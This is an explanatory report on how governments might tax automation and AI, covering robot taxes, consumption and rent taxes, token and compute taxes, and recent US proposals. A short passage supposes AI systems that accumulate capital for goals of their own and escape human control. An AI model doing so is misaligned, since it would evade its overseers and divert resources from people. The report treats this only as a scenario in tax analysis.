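All these planners accept lower output in return for more equality. There is also an efficiency case for slowing automation, even for a government with no interest in redistribution, because displaced workers take time to find new work and usually can't borrow while they look.

Suppose a legal secretary who earns $50,000 loses the job to an AI system. The secretary trains for three years, on an income of $20,000 a year, for another occupation that also pays $50,000. Borrowing against the future salary would spread the loss over many years, but few banks would make that loan, so the secretary's spending falls by up to 60 percent. An extra dollar during training is worth far more to the secretary than a dollar ten years later.

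The law firm that bought the system has no reason to consider this. It weighs the cost of the system today against savings in later years, using a market interest rate that reflects the choices of people who can save and borrow. The secretary's losses come at the worst time, and any benefits, such as cheaper services or higher wages, come late. A temporary tax on automation delays some of the losses and reduces the number of people who have to retrain at once.

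Loans or income support during retraining would address the problem more directly, and a government that provided enough of either would need the tax less. But the support has to last as long as the retraining, and unemployment benefits often run out sooner.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, cite a related argument by Falk and Tsoukalas. When a firm lays off workers, they spend less at other businesses, and the firm ignores those businesses' losses. If many firms lay off workers at once, they could all end up with fewer customers than they expected. This argument for a tax is stronger when interest rates are already near zero, because otherwise a central bank can try to restore spending by cutting rates.

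### Does the tax code already favour machines?

Another argument for taxing machines is that the US tax code already favours them over workers. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate that the US taxes labour at 25 percent but equipment and software at only 5 percent, down from about 10 percent before the 2017 tax reform. They argue that this gap leads firms to automate too much.

The tax on labour applies to the whole cost of a worker, while the tax on a machine applies only to its return. Someone who takes home $30,000 therefore costs the employer $40,000, or 33 percent more. Suppose a $100 machine loses $15 of its value each year and has to earn its owner $7.80 after tax. It must bring in $22.80 a year without tax and $23.21 with a 5 percent tax on the return, only 1.8 percent more.

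Suppose software that costs $38,000 a year before tax can do the $40,000 worker's job. Tax raises its cost to about $38,700, so the employer buys it. If the worker never finds another job, the economy has spent $38,000 to replace work that the worker would have done for $30,000, and the Treasury has lost $10,000 and gained about $700. But if another employer soon hires the worker for $40,000, the economy has both the software's output and the worker's, so nothing is wasted. The gap between the two taxes does the most harm when displaced workers stay out of work.

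The gap is much smaller under Michel's estimates, described earlier. With his rates of 17 percent on labour and 30 percent on investment, roughly the middle of his range, tax adds 20 percent to the cost of the worker and 15 percent to the yearly cost of the machine. A machine's price also includes the wages of the people who built it, which governments have already taxed.

A government could also close the gap between taxes on labour and capital by cutting taxes on pay. It would do so if it followed standard theory, which, as Korinek and Lockwood summarise it, is against taxing the normal return on capital. But it would then lose the revenue it was trying to protect.

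The 5.1 percent robot tax that Rebelo and colleagues recommend for the first decade is equivalent to taxing the machine's return at about 13 percent. That is roughly twice the 6 percent rate that the Congressional Budget Office expects equipment to face over the coming decade, but half the rate on labour. So the robot-tax models support taxing machines somewhat more than the United States does now, but not as much as labour.

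If Congress taxed all equipment more heavily, it would also raise the cost of tractors and hospital scanners, which often make workers more productive. To avoid that, officials would have to decide which machines replace people, but the same software may replace one employee and help another. South Korea took a simpler route and reduced its tax breaks for investment in automation. Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting this may be a cost-effective way to create jobs. European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but did not adopt one, according to Dizikes.

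### When office workers look at manual jobs

The robot models assume that machines hurt lower-paid workers and help better-paid ones, but AI may do the opposite. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy with two kinds of capital. In the model, ordinary machines raise the pay of cognitive workers relative to manual workers, and AI lowers it.

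Suppose an accountant earns $50 an hour and an electrician $40. The planner must keep accountants from working less and settling for an electrician's income. AI makes this easier by narrowing the wage gap, so at this stage the planner should subsidise AI and tax ordinary machines.

As AI improves, the accountant's wage falls to $30 an hour and the electrician's rises to $45. An accountant who works 40 hours earns $1,200 a week, which an electrician can earn in less than 27 hours. Electricians, rather than accountants, might now choose a short week, and more AI makes that more tempting. The advice therefore reverses, and the planner should tax AI and subsidise ordinary machines.

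Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka describe this threshold as the point at which cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. Nobody changes occupation in their model, so the result depends on relative wages. A government could therefore watch for the threshold in ordinary pay statistics. They also show that a universal basic income would not change the result, because people receive it whatever they earn. The model doesn't determine how high the tax should be or when the threshold will arrive. It also assumes that all AI affects wages in the same direction, although a system that replaces an accountant might make a surgeon more valuable.

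Before the threshold, this advice would cost money, because the government would be subsidising AI while it lost tax on office workers' pay.

### Steering automation and raising revenue

These models can justify a modest tax that protects wages and keeps people working while the labour force adjusts. The rate is chosen to influence what firms do, and the revenue is a by-product. Rebelo and colleagues contrast their reasoning with Gates's. In their model, automation raises output and total tax revenue, so the government has no lost revenue to replace.

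A tax at the rates these papers suggest would also raise little. If total pay is 245 times spending on robots, Costinot and Werning's 4.28 percent tax raises about $1 for every $1,400 raised by a 25 percent tax on labour. AI would be a larger base, but even if American firms spent $1 trillion a year on it, a 5 percent tax would raise at most $50 billion, about 1 percent of federal receipts.

Replacing lost taxes on pay would take much higher rates. In the example of a $60,000 AI system that took over a $100,000 job, the government needed a 43 percent tax on the system to recover the $25,800 it had collected from the job. The employer would still choose AI, because the system would cost $85,800 with the tax. But an $80,000 system would cost $114,400 with the tax, so the employer would keep the worker. The government would collect the old taxes on pay, but the work would use $20,000 a year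 more of the economy's resources than necessary, which is the waste that Diamond and Mirrlees warned about.

The two aims also call for different timing. In Rebelo and colleagues' model, the best robot tax is zero once robots do all the routine work, because no routine wages are left to protect. But that is when a government that depends on taxes on pay would most need new revenue. Korinek and Lockwood consider only how to raise revenue. They would tax consumption first, and tax robots and computing power only later, when AI systems themselves absorb much of the economy's output.

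## Consumption, rents and AI capital: what to tax if wages fade

Korinek and Lockwood base their choice of tax on who uses the economy's output. They expect a period when machines do most of the work but people still buy most of the output. In that period, they would rely on a tax on household spending. Later, AI systems might own most of the capital and use its output to build more AI. Household spending would then be a small part of the economy, and governments would have to tax the AI's capital directly. Korinek has an unpaid seat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which these taxes could affect. According to the editor's note on the paper, Anthropic had no input into it.

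### Why a tax on spending is also a tax on wealth

Nadia earns $100,000 this year and has no savings. Omar has no job but has inherited $100,000. If the government adds a 25 percent tax to the price of everything, each can buy $80,000 of goods and pay $20,000 in tax.

The government could get the same result with a 20 percent tax on Nadia's pay and a one-time 20 percent levy on Omar's inheritance. These rates are lower than the 25 percent consumption tax only because the consumption tax is a percentage of the price before tax. In general, a consumption tax at rate *t* is equivalent to a tax of *t*/(1 + *t*) on pay and existing wealth.

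The two systems also match if Nadia and Omar invest their money for a year at 10 percent before they spend it. They no longer match if the government taxes investment returns.

| Tax | Goods each can buy now | Goods each can buy in a year | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent on spending | $80,000 | $88,000 | 10 percent |
| 20 percent on pay and existing wealth | $80,000 | $88,000 | 10 percent |
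| 20 percent on pay, existing wealth and investment returns | $80,000 | $86,400 | 8 percent |

A consumption tax that always takes a fifth of what people spend gives them no reason to spend sooner. A tax on returns takes a larger share from people who wait longer. If investments return 5 percent a year, a 20 percent tax on the returns means that someone who saves for thirty years can buy 25 percent less than they could without the tax.

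The rate has to stay constant for this to work. If Omar expects it to double next year, he will spend now. Trammell and Patel see the opposite risk with a tax on the spending of the rich. If a government can't commit to keeping the tax, the rich may delay spending until a year when it is lower.

The equivalence also shows who loses when a government introduces the tax. Omar expected to buy $100,000 of goods and can now buy $80,000. The same happens to a pensioner who already paid income tax on the wages she saved. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that an unexpected rise in a consumption tax is an implicit levy on existing wealth. They don't propose an explicit levy, because people would see it as expropriation and fear another one.

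Korinek and Lockwood also prove that a government could replace any tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax and leave nobody worse off. The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that their earning power never changes. In reality, someone who lives from payday to payday gains nothing when the government stops taxing the normal return on savings, but pays higher prices in the shops.

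### What rate a government would need

American governments at all levels collect about 25 percent of GDP in tax, and household consumption is about two thirds of GDP. From these figures, Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent would raise the same revenue. With that tax, $100 of shopping would cost $137.50. A flat tax on personal income would have to be about 31 percent to raise the same amount.

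The figure assumes that the tax covers all spending, including rent, medical care and school fees. If Congress exempted half of that spending, the rate on the rest would have to be 75 percent. Hungary's standard VAT rate, the highest in the European Union, is 27 percent. Replacing only federal revenue, about 17 percent of GDP, would take a rate of about 26 percent on all spending.

A consumption tax can still raise revenue when people without jobs have little to spend, because if the economy produces as much for people to consume as before, someone must be buying it. Suppose Omar now owns all the machines, which produce $100,000 of goods a year beyond what he needs to replace worn-out ones, and Nadia has lost her job. The government taxes all spending and gives each of them half the revenue.

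| Consumption tax | Omar's goods | Nadia's goods |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $0 |
| 37.5 percent | $86,400 | $13,600 |
| 100 percent | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| 400 percent | $60,000 | $40,000 |

At 37.5 percent, the government collects $37,500 and gives Nadia $18,750. She pays about $5,100 of that back in tax when she spends it. So recipients of public support still pay the tax, but the new money comes from the owners.

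A 400 percent consumption tax would be ruinous today because a day's work would buy so little that many people would stop working. If machines did all the work, the tax would have no work to discourage. Korinek and Lockwood find that the government could then raise the rate as high as it liked, even to the point where everyone consumed almost the same amount, without reducing investment.

### What limits a consumption tax

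The very rich spend little of what they own, which in theory only postpones a consumption tax. If an investor reinvests $1 billion for thirty years at 7 percent, it grows to $7.6 billion. A 25 percent consumption tax then collects $1.5 billion when she spends it. Discounted at the same 7 percent, that is worth $200 million today, the same as an immediate 20 percent levy. But the government has to fund public services for thirty years before it receives the money, and if her heirs keep reinvesting, it may never collect the tax.

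Trammell and Patel expect capital to end up in very few hands even if a government taxes consumption at a flat rate and shares the revenue equally, because the rich save more and often earn higher returns. They prefer a progressive tax on capital, partly because capital gives its owners power as well as income.

A consumption tax works better on owners who borrow. The founder who borrowed $20 million against shares, and so owed no tax on their growth, would pay $4 million of the loan in a 25 percent consumption tax on spending it.

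Foreign owners mostly spend their income in their own countries, where the host country's consumption tax doesn't apply. Bastani and colleagues find that if foreigners supply all the extra machines, European deficits rise even when governments hold public services at today's level, which would otherwise reduce deficits.

High rates also encourage evasion. With a 37.5 percent tax, a plumber and a customer who settle a $1,000 job in cash and don't report it can split the $375 they save. A VAT is harder to evade than a retail sales tax because each business in the supply chain pays part of it and needs invoices to reclaim the tax on its own purchases. The United States has no federal VAT, so Congress would have to create one.

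Commenting on an earlier draft in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) thinks a shift to consumption taxes would be easier than it sounds. Most rich countries already have VATs. The United States lets people deduct many forms of saving, so for most households its income tax already resembles a progressive consumption tax. Weinzierl also expects AI to make people rich enough that low rates would suffice. If consumption quadrupled and governments bought only what they buy now, the 37.5 percent rate would fall to about 9 percent, though governments have rarely limited their spending this way.

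Poorer households would pay a larger share of their income in consumption tax. At a 37.5 percent rate, a household that earns $40,000 and spends it all would pay about 27 percent of its income, while one that earns $500,000 and spends half would pay about 14 percent. Giving each household $10,000 would reduce those shares to about 9 and 12 percent, counting the tax on spending the money, but the government would need a higher rate to fund the payments. It could instead tax each household's income minus its savings, at rates that rise with the amount spent.

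Growiec and colleagues compare several taxes whose revenue the government divides equally among people, and find that a consumption tax reduces inequality less than a capital tax. The consumption tax falls on wages and on the payments people receive, whereas the capital tax falls only on income that goes mostly to the rich. But their framework leaves out the effect of taxes on saving, which is Korinek and Lockwood's main reason for avoiding capital taxes. The result therefore matters more to a government that cares more about how income is distributed than about increasing it.

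The model of the American economy in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) shows how easily tax advice can change. In the July version, robots and AI become 50 percent more productive, and the government changes one tax at a time and gives the extra revenue to unskilled workers. The best consumption tax rate is 66.8 percent, which raises welfare by the equivalent of 9.2 percent of consumption, while the best capital income tax brings almost no gain.

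Output falls by 20.5 percent, though, mainly because people work less when their pay buys less. Automation has little to do with the high rate, since the model's best rate without automation is already 63 percent. Nakatani and Miyamoto warn against taking the number literally. Another 2026 version of the paper recommended cutting the consumption tax in its main simulation.

### Why some goods would carry a higher tax

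Most economists would tax nearly all goods at the same rate. Under the conditions Atkinson and Stiglitz set out in 1976, a progressive tax on earnings can achieve the same redistribution as taxing yachts at a higher rate than food, and do so more efficiently. That argument weakens if few people have earnings to tax.

A uniform tax also has side effects that are small at today's rates. Suppose a dishwasher load costs $1 in electricity, tablets and wear, while washing the same dishes by hand costs 20 cents in detergent and takes half an hour. A 100 percent tax raises the price gap from 80 cents to $1.60 but doesn't tax the half hour, so some people switch to washing by hand. The government could offset this with a higher tax on detergent. It could also put higher taxes on other goods that people use alongside things it can't tax or things sellers often hide from it.

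The waste from such distortions grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so a rate three times as high causes about nine times the waste. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect that taxing different goods at different rates will become worthwhile as consumption taxes rise. Weinzierl doubts that this would be worth the complexity, especially if AI makes everyone much richer.

If evasion or politics keeps the consumption tax low, Korinek and Lockwood also accept some tax on the normal return. The first percentage point does very little harm. People save until another dollar saved is worth about the same to them as a dollar spent, so a small tax changes only decisions that hardly mattered to them. The tax also raises revenue from everyone's existing investments, most of which belong to the rich. The harm grows with the rate, so the best rate is above zero but limited.

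### Taxing rent but not investment

Economic rent is a better target than the normal return, because the owner would have made the investment without it. Economists have recommended taxing land since at least the nineteenth century. If a data centre developer drives up the price of a field from $10,000 to $100,000 an acre, the farmer has done nothing to earn the increase, and a tax on it won't reduce the amount of land.

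Governments have used taxes on land and natural resources much less than economic theory supports. One reason is that they have to separate the value of land from the value of what people have added to it. This is hard because, as Trammell and Patel point out, nobody sells a farm's irrigation system separately from its soil. Trammell and Patel also estimate that owners of natural resources receive at most about 5 percent of world income. If the American share is similar, a 100 percent tax would raise at most about a fifth of what American governments collect now. The rate couldn't go higher, because nobody would want to own land that was taxed more than it earned.

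Korinek and Lockwood's other sources of rent have similar complications:

- **Radio spectrum and satellite orbits.** The supply is fixed, and many governments already collect some of the rent by auctioning spectrum licences.
- **Rare earth deposits.** Known deposits are fixed, but a heavy tax would discourage companies from looking for more.
- **Unique datasets.** A hospital's old records exist whatever the tax, but a company that expects a tax on its data may collect less of it.
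- **Monopoly profit.** A government can tax it or use competition law to reduce it. Competition would turn the rent into lower prices, which help customers but, as the earlier examples showed, leave little to tax.

Rent is easier to tax with a method that doesn't require identifying it, such as a cash-flow tax. Under this tax, a company deducts the full cost of an investment immediately but cannot deduct interest, and the government pays its share of any loss. At a 50 percent rate, the government would in effect pay half the cost of the chips in the earlier expensing example and take half of what they bring in. Like the Treasury in that example, it would gain only if the chips earned more than the normal return.

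The company pays the other half of the cost and keeps the other half of the proceeds. Its percentage return is the same with or without the tax, so any investment that was worth making still is. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds the same for a proportional tax on profit, which reduces the profit from every choice by the same percentage and so leaves the most profitable choice unchanged. The paper treats this as a defect because it aims to slow automation, but it is what a finance ministry wants from a tax on rent.

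American corporate tax already allows immediate deductions for equipment, but it also lets companies deduct interest and makes them carry losses forward. Under a 50 percent cash-flow tax, the government would pay $5 billion to an AI developer that lost $10 billion. Few politicians would want to defend that payment, but without it the tax would discourage risky investments.

Suppose ten start-ups each spend $100 million training an AI model. Nine fail, and the tenth brings in $1.2 billion a year later. Together, the investors have turned $1 billion into $1.2 billion, a 20 percent return. If that is the least they would accept for the risk, they have earned no rent, even though the tenth company made twelve times its money.

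A 50 percent windfall tax on that company's $1.1 billion profit would leave the investors with $650 million, and nobody would fund the next ten start-ups. Under the cash-flow tax, the government would refund $500 million at the start, including its share of the money invested in the failures, and collect $600 million at the end. The investors would still earn 20 percent. An official who looks only at the successful company can't tell whether its profit is rent or the return on a risky investment that usually fails.

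### When AI owns the capital

Korinek and Lockwood describe three ways in which AI's output might bypass household spending. A few owners could become so rich that they reinvest almost everything. AI systems could gather resources for goals of their own. Or a government or charity could run AI for the public and have to decide how much of the output to hand out.

In one model, an AI entity owns all capital and spends part of the output on its own purposes. The government can't tax that part, but it taxes the rest, and people live entirely on the revenue. Setting the tax is like deciding how much timber to cut from a forest, because output taxed now can't be reinvested to produce more revenue later.

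Suppose an AI's $100 of capital grows to $120 in a year, after the AI's own spending. A 4 percent tax on the whole $120, including the surviving capital, gives people $4.80 and leaves $115.20 to grow. The $4.80 is 24 percent of the year's $20 gain, so the tax is much heavier than a 4 percent income tax.

If *β* is how much people value consumption next year relative to this year, the best tax is 1 − *β*. The derivation has three steps:

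1. Raising the tax rate *τ* gives people a larger share of the capital every year. The benefit is proportional to 1/*τ*, because an extra dollar matters less to people who already have more.
2. It also slows growth every year, and the losses accumulate. Their total is proportional to *β*/((1 − *β*)(1 − *τ*)), so patient people lose more.
3. The two are equal when *τ* = 1 − *β*. Economists often estimate *β* at about 0.96, which gives 4 percent.

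In this version, neither the AI's productivity nor the share it keeps affects the rate. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people richer later, so they have less need to save now. The two effects cancel exactly.

Korinek and Lockwood consider it more realistic to assume that people dislike being poor now and rich later. Under that assumption, if capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax, the best tax rate rises to about 11 percent. People get about $12.70 in the first year instead of $4.80, but the capital grows by 7 percent a year instead of 15. After about 14 years, they would receive more each year under the lower tax.

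If people were more patient and valued next year's consumption at 0.99 of this year's, the first formula would give 1 percent and the second about 9 percent. The 4 percent figure therefore depends heavily on how patient people are assumed to be, and a government that gave future generations nearly equal weight would take almost nothing for the people alive today.

Existing corporate taxes could be a starting point, since they already apply to legal entities that aren't people. But governments allow deductions for equipment and interest partly to avoid taxing the normal return, which this tax is meant to reach. Korinek and Lockwood would add a windfall tax on any rent the AI earns, though that tax would also have trouble distinguishing rent from reward for risk.

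### Work, legitimacy and control

Weinzierl thinks displaced workers are a bigger problem than the choice of tax. Korinek and Lockwood distribute the revenue equally, as a universal basic income. Weinzierl expects this to do little for people who have lost their occupations, and would rather use consumption tax revenue to subsidize wages. The subsidies could support low-paid work that people find meaningful, and new work in areas such as space.

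Korinek and Lockwood reply that a government should tie support to work only if work has benefits that people overlook when they decide whether to take a job, such as social ties, political stability or a structure to the day. Otherwise, they argue, people are better off if they can choose whether to work. The disagreement is about how large those benefits are, and neither paper measures them.

Weinzierl also argues that a tax on capital can be worth having even if other taxes are more efficient. Most countries tax dividends, interest and corporate profits despite decades of advice against taxing the normal return. He suggests that these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate. That legitimacy would matter more if AI's owners became enormously rich, and slightly slower growth would be less of a concern.

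His sharpest question is why an AI that people no longer control would pay tax. He sees little difficulty in taxing the owners of an AI that people still control, but doubts that taxation would mean anything otherwise. This objection is strong if AI systems pursue their own goals, but much weaker if a few rich owners reinvest everything or if a government or charity runs the AI. The harvesting calculation applies to those cases too.

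Even obedient AI could move abroad. Trammell and Patel start with equal amounts of capital in two countries and let investors send all new investment to the one with lower taxes. That country has twice as much capital as the other after around a decade at a 5 percent return, and in less than a year at a 100 percent return. They think a tax on capital would need international agreement, which would be harder to reach because the country that attracted the most capital could outgrow all the others.

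## Taxes on AI tokens, computing power and data centres

A general consumption tax raises revenue from AI only when households spend money on it or on what it produces. In 2026 several American politicians and some technology executives proposed more direct taxes on AI use, the computers that run AI, or the electricity those computers consume.

### What a token tax charges for

An AI language model handles text as tokens, which are usually short words or parts of longer ones. AI companies charge business customers by the token. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes. A law firm that has it read a 40,000-token contract and write a 2,000-token summary pays 25 cents. A 10 percent token tax would add 2.5 cents.

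*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines a token tax as a surcharge on model use, applied at the point of sale. The cloud company that runs the model would collect the billing records, calculate the tax and report it to the government, and the AI company would pay the tax.

Supporters see the tax as a payroll tax for machines. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, describes the price of a token as the "wage paid for machine labor". Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has suggested a rate of 10 percent. That would be $6,000 a year on the $60,000 AI system in the earlier example, close to the $7,100 the employer used to pay as its half of the payroll tax.

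### A fixed charge or a percentage

A government could charge a fixed amount per token or a percentage of the price. The choice matters because AI prices fall quickly. Suppose a company sells tokens at $10 per million, and the government charges either 50 cents per million or 5 percent of the price. The price then falls to $1, and customers use four times as many tokens.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
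| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Tokens sold | 1 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Sales | $10 million | $4 million |
| Fixed charge of 50 cents per million | $500,000 (5 percent of sales) | $2 million (50 percent of sales) |
| Tax of 5 percent | $500,000 | $200,000 |

The fixed charge would raise less than $2 million, because a 50 percent tax would deter some customers. Revenue from the percentage tax falls with the price and would recover only if customers used ten times as many tokens. Wossnig cites an estimate by the writer Dave Friedman that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year. At that pace, a fixed charge that began at 5 percent of the price would reach 1,000 percent a year later unless the government kept cutting it.

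Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California in 2026, wanted to charge large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data they process, according to his campaign's *Tom Steyer Unveils "A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era" Plan*. If the unit were a token, even a tenth of a cent would come to $1,000 per million tokens, 100 times the $10 price in the example. A 5 percent charge on that $10 price would be one twenty-thousandth of a cent per token.

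The Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* compares token taxes with the "bit tax" proposed in the 1990s for data sent over the internet. A bit tax that added one cent to a 10-kilobyte email would add $2,000 to a 2-gigabyte film.

### The bill by Casar and colleagues

Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026. The bill would tax large AI companies at 2 percent of the value of the tokens their models process or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services, whichever is greater. Both rates would rise as unemployment climbs above 5 percent, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

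The token calculation gives the higher tax only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which will mostly happen when a company gives AI away. Suppose a chatbot earns $1 billion from subscribers, but the tokens it processes, including those for free users, would be worth $4 billion at market prices. The company would owe $80 million on the tokens instead of $30 million on the revenue. The tax would therefore raise money from free services, which VAT generally can't do, but officials would have to estimate the value of tokens that nobody bought.

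The trigger is a rough measure of AI's effects. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a bill-tracking service, the rates depend on U-4, which counts people who have given up looking for work as well as the unemployed. U-4 would rise in a recession unrelated to AI. It would barely move if displaced workers took worse-paid jobs or retired early, although the Treasury would still lose revenue.

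All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, which would give grants to states, cities, schools, unions and nonprofits to create jobs in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health cover and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. If each job cost $60,000 a year, a million jobs would cost $60 billion a year. At the starting tax rate of 3 percent, raising that much would take $2 trillion in annual AI sales.

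The House referred the bill to two committees, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), and has not voted on it. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Casar could reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers, but President Trump could veto it.

### Taxing computing power, chips and electricity

A compute tax applies to the hardware or computing power behind AI. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, lists hours of chip use, processing power and data-centre electricity as possible bases. One version would charge for each floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step. Irwin and colleagues point out that if engineers halve the FLOPs a model needs to write a website's code, the tax halves too, even though the code replaces as much human work as before.

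A government could also tax the chips when a data centre buys them. Ramzanali includes a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips among 34 options. A chip tax is easy to collect because few companies sell advanced chips, but the buyer pays it before earning anything from them.

Electricity is easier to measure than tokens because data centres already have meters. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year would owe about $88 million, which is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars it costs to build and equip. The tax would probably stop few projects, but it would also raise little revenue.

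Senator Ron Wyden would instead tax the gross receipts of data centre operators at a low single-digit rate. Many of the largest companies use their data centres for their own AI and so make no sale to tax. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would assign each such data centre minimum receipts based on its costs. For example, if a data centre cost $10 billion to build and equip, the rules might count that as $2 billion a year for five years. Adding $500 million in yearly running costs and a 20 percent markup would give yearly receipts of $3 billion, so a 3 percent tax would raise $90 million a year.

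The plan would reduce the tax on smaller operators in proportion to the equipment they installed before 2024. It would also cover data centres in space that serve American customers, but it leaves open how to treat data centres in other countries. *Senator Wyden's AI Tax* (Michel, 2026) warns that the tax could take more than 100 percent of some data centres' profit. Digital services taxes can also exceed the profit of companies with thin margins.

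### How these taxes compare with payroll tax

The Congressional Budget Office expected the federal government to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

| Tax | Revenue per year | Share of federal payroll tax |
|---|---|---|
| Casar's 3 percent, for every $100 billion of AI sales | $3 billion | 0.17 percent |
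| Weinberg's 10 percent, for every $100 billion of token sales | $10 billion | 0.56 percent |
| Salinas's one cent per kilowatt-hour | $1.76 billion | 0.10 percent |

A 3 percent levy on AI sales would replace a tenth of payroll tax only if those sales reached $6 trillion, about a fifth of American GDP. Salinas's projection implies that a tax on data centres' electricity would apply to 176 billion kilowatt-hours. Raising the same amount from that base would take a tax of about a dollar per kilowatt-hour, many times the price of the electricity. Gordon and Patel, in a post that Leddy quotes, say a tax on AI would probably do "far less than its supporters hope".

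### Why Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses

A token tax on a household's chatbot payments works like a sales tax, because the household is consuming the service. Korinek and Lockwood accept such a tax, and add that governments may want to tax easily monitored digital services more heavily than goods that people can sell off the books.

A factory that buys tokens to help design a part is using AI as an input. The production-efficiency result implies that taxing inputs leads firms to produce more wastefully. Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution.

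A tax on business use can also fall on the same value more than once. Suppose an AI company sells $100 of tokens to a software firm, which uses them in a tool that it sells to an accountant for $200. If both sales count as AI revenue, a 3 percent tax raises $3 and then $6, a total of $9, or 4.5 percent of the final price. A company that made both the model and the tool would owe only $6, so the tax would favour the largest AI companies over the smaller firms that build on their models.

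Politicians often want to tax business use of AI rather than consumer use. Steyer's campaign told Bloomberg Government that his tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers. Casar wants to slow job losses as well as raise money, and a tax that exempts employers can't slow them.

Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a way to remove employers' tax incentive to replace people with AI, but they would exempt a chatbot that one business sells to another. An employer that replaced its office staff with AI would then owe nothing on the tokens, so the incentive would remain.

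A tax on household AI use alone would not raise much either. If all 115 million American adults who use AI paid $20 a month for it, a 10 percent tax would raise $2.8 billion a year. Korinek and Lockwood see this tax as a minor part of a tax on all household spending.

### Whether anyone can count the tokens

Each AI company writes its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Friedman objects that a company could reduce its tax by writing one that produces fewer tokens. If a new tokenizer split a report into 650 tokens instead of 1,300, the tax on that report would halve under a fixed charge per token. Under a percentage tax, it would stay the same as long as the customer paid the same price. Friedman's objection is therefore strong against Steyer's fixed charge but weak against Casar's percentage tax.

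The same sentence can also use more tokens in one language than in another, so a fixed charge per token could tax people differently depending on the language they write in. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates to correct for this.

Casar's answer to doubts about metering, in an article for The American Prospect, is that AI companies already track usage in order to bill their largest customers. But a company could report fewer tokens to the tax authority than it charges for. Irwin and colleagues propose three checks:

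1. The cloud company compares the AI company's reported tokens with its own logs.
2. If that fails, officials charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway has used a similar method to tax oil companies.
3. As a last resort, the AI company has to show auditors how its model produced the text.

Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two checks are not yet reliable, so for now auditors would need the third, which could expose trade secrets. Many models also write reasoning that customers never see. Where one company owns both the cloud and the model, the first check would amount to the company auditing itself.

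Most of this is unnecessary for a percentage tax on what customers pay, because the tax authority needs invoices, which it already audits for other taxes. Token counts matter when there is no separate price, as with free chatbots or AI included in an office program.

### Foreign models and models that companies run themselves

Friedman also argues that a tax on American AI companies would act as a subsidy for foreign ones. Irwin and colleagues would avoid this by taxing tokens where the customer is, so a Chinese company selling to a customer in Ohio would owe the same tax as an American one. Many countries already make foreign sellers collect VAT this way. This method works best with large companies that want to keep selling in the country, since a small foreign supplier may not register.

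For countries other than the United States, the harder problem is the kind of American retaliation that digital services taxes provoked. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, noting that the European Union passed data-protection and AI laws despite American opposition. A joint tax would be harder to punish, but several European countries had digital services taxes at the same time and still faced tariff threats.

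A company can avoid buying tokens by downloading an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy, and running it on its own computers. Irwin and colleagues propose an international registry of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, which would be a large system to enforce a small tax. Casar's bill would instead tax the company that runs the model if it uses the model to cut workforce costs.

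That rule requires officials to determine why a company employs fewer people. Bunn and Muresianu (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, describe the same difficulty with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. Few eligible people used it, largely because it is hard to show that trade caused a particular layoff.

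A tax on electricity would reach a company that runs its own model in the United States but miss an American customer who uses a data centre in Canada. A token tax would reach the customer but miss the company. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining a token tax with a tax on computing, which would close part of each gap but require running two new taxes.

In a country that imports AI, a tax on computing would also miss the foreign owner's rent, whereas a percentage tax on AI sales would work much like the revenue levy in Wossnig's simulation.

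### What data centres already pay

Loudoun County in Virginia collected almost $1 billion in property tax from data centres in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Data centers*. The county's annual tax per $100 of assessed value is $4.15 on data-centre equipment and $0.805 on land and buildings. The tax on servers assessed at $700,000 is therefore about $29,000 a year, compared with about $5,600 on a house of the same value.

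The equipment tax is already a kind of compute tax, and Virginia still has more data centres than any other state. The revenue helped the county cut its tax rate on land and buildings from $1.145 in 2016, which saves the owner of that house about $2,400 a year. County officials say the county receives about $26 in tax for every $1 it spends on services to data centres, according to Columbia Gorge News.

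But Virginia exempts data centre equipment from sales tax. The exemption cost the state $1.9 billion in 2025, about twice what Loudoun collected. AI companies replace their equipment often, so they benefit repeatedly. The state bears this loss, while the counties collect the property tax. Neither figure shows how many data centres Virginia would have without the exemption.

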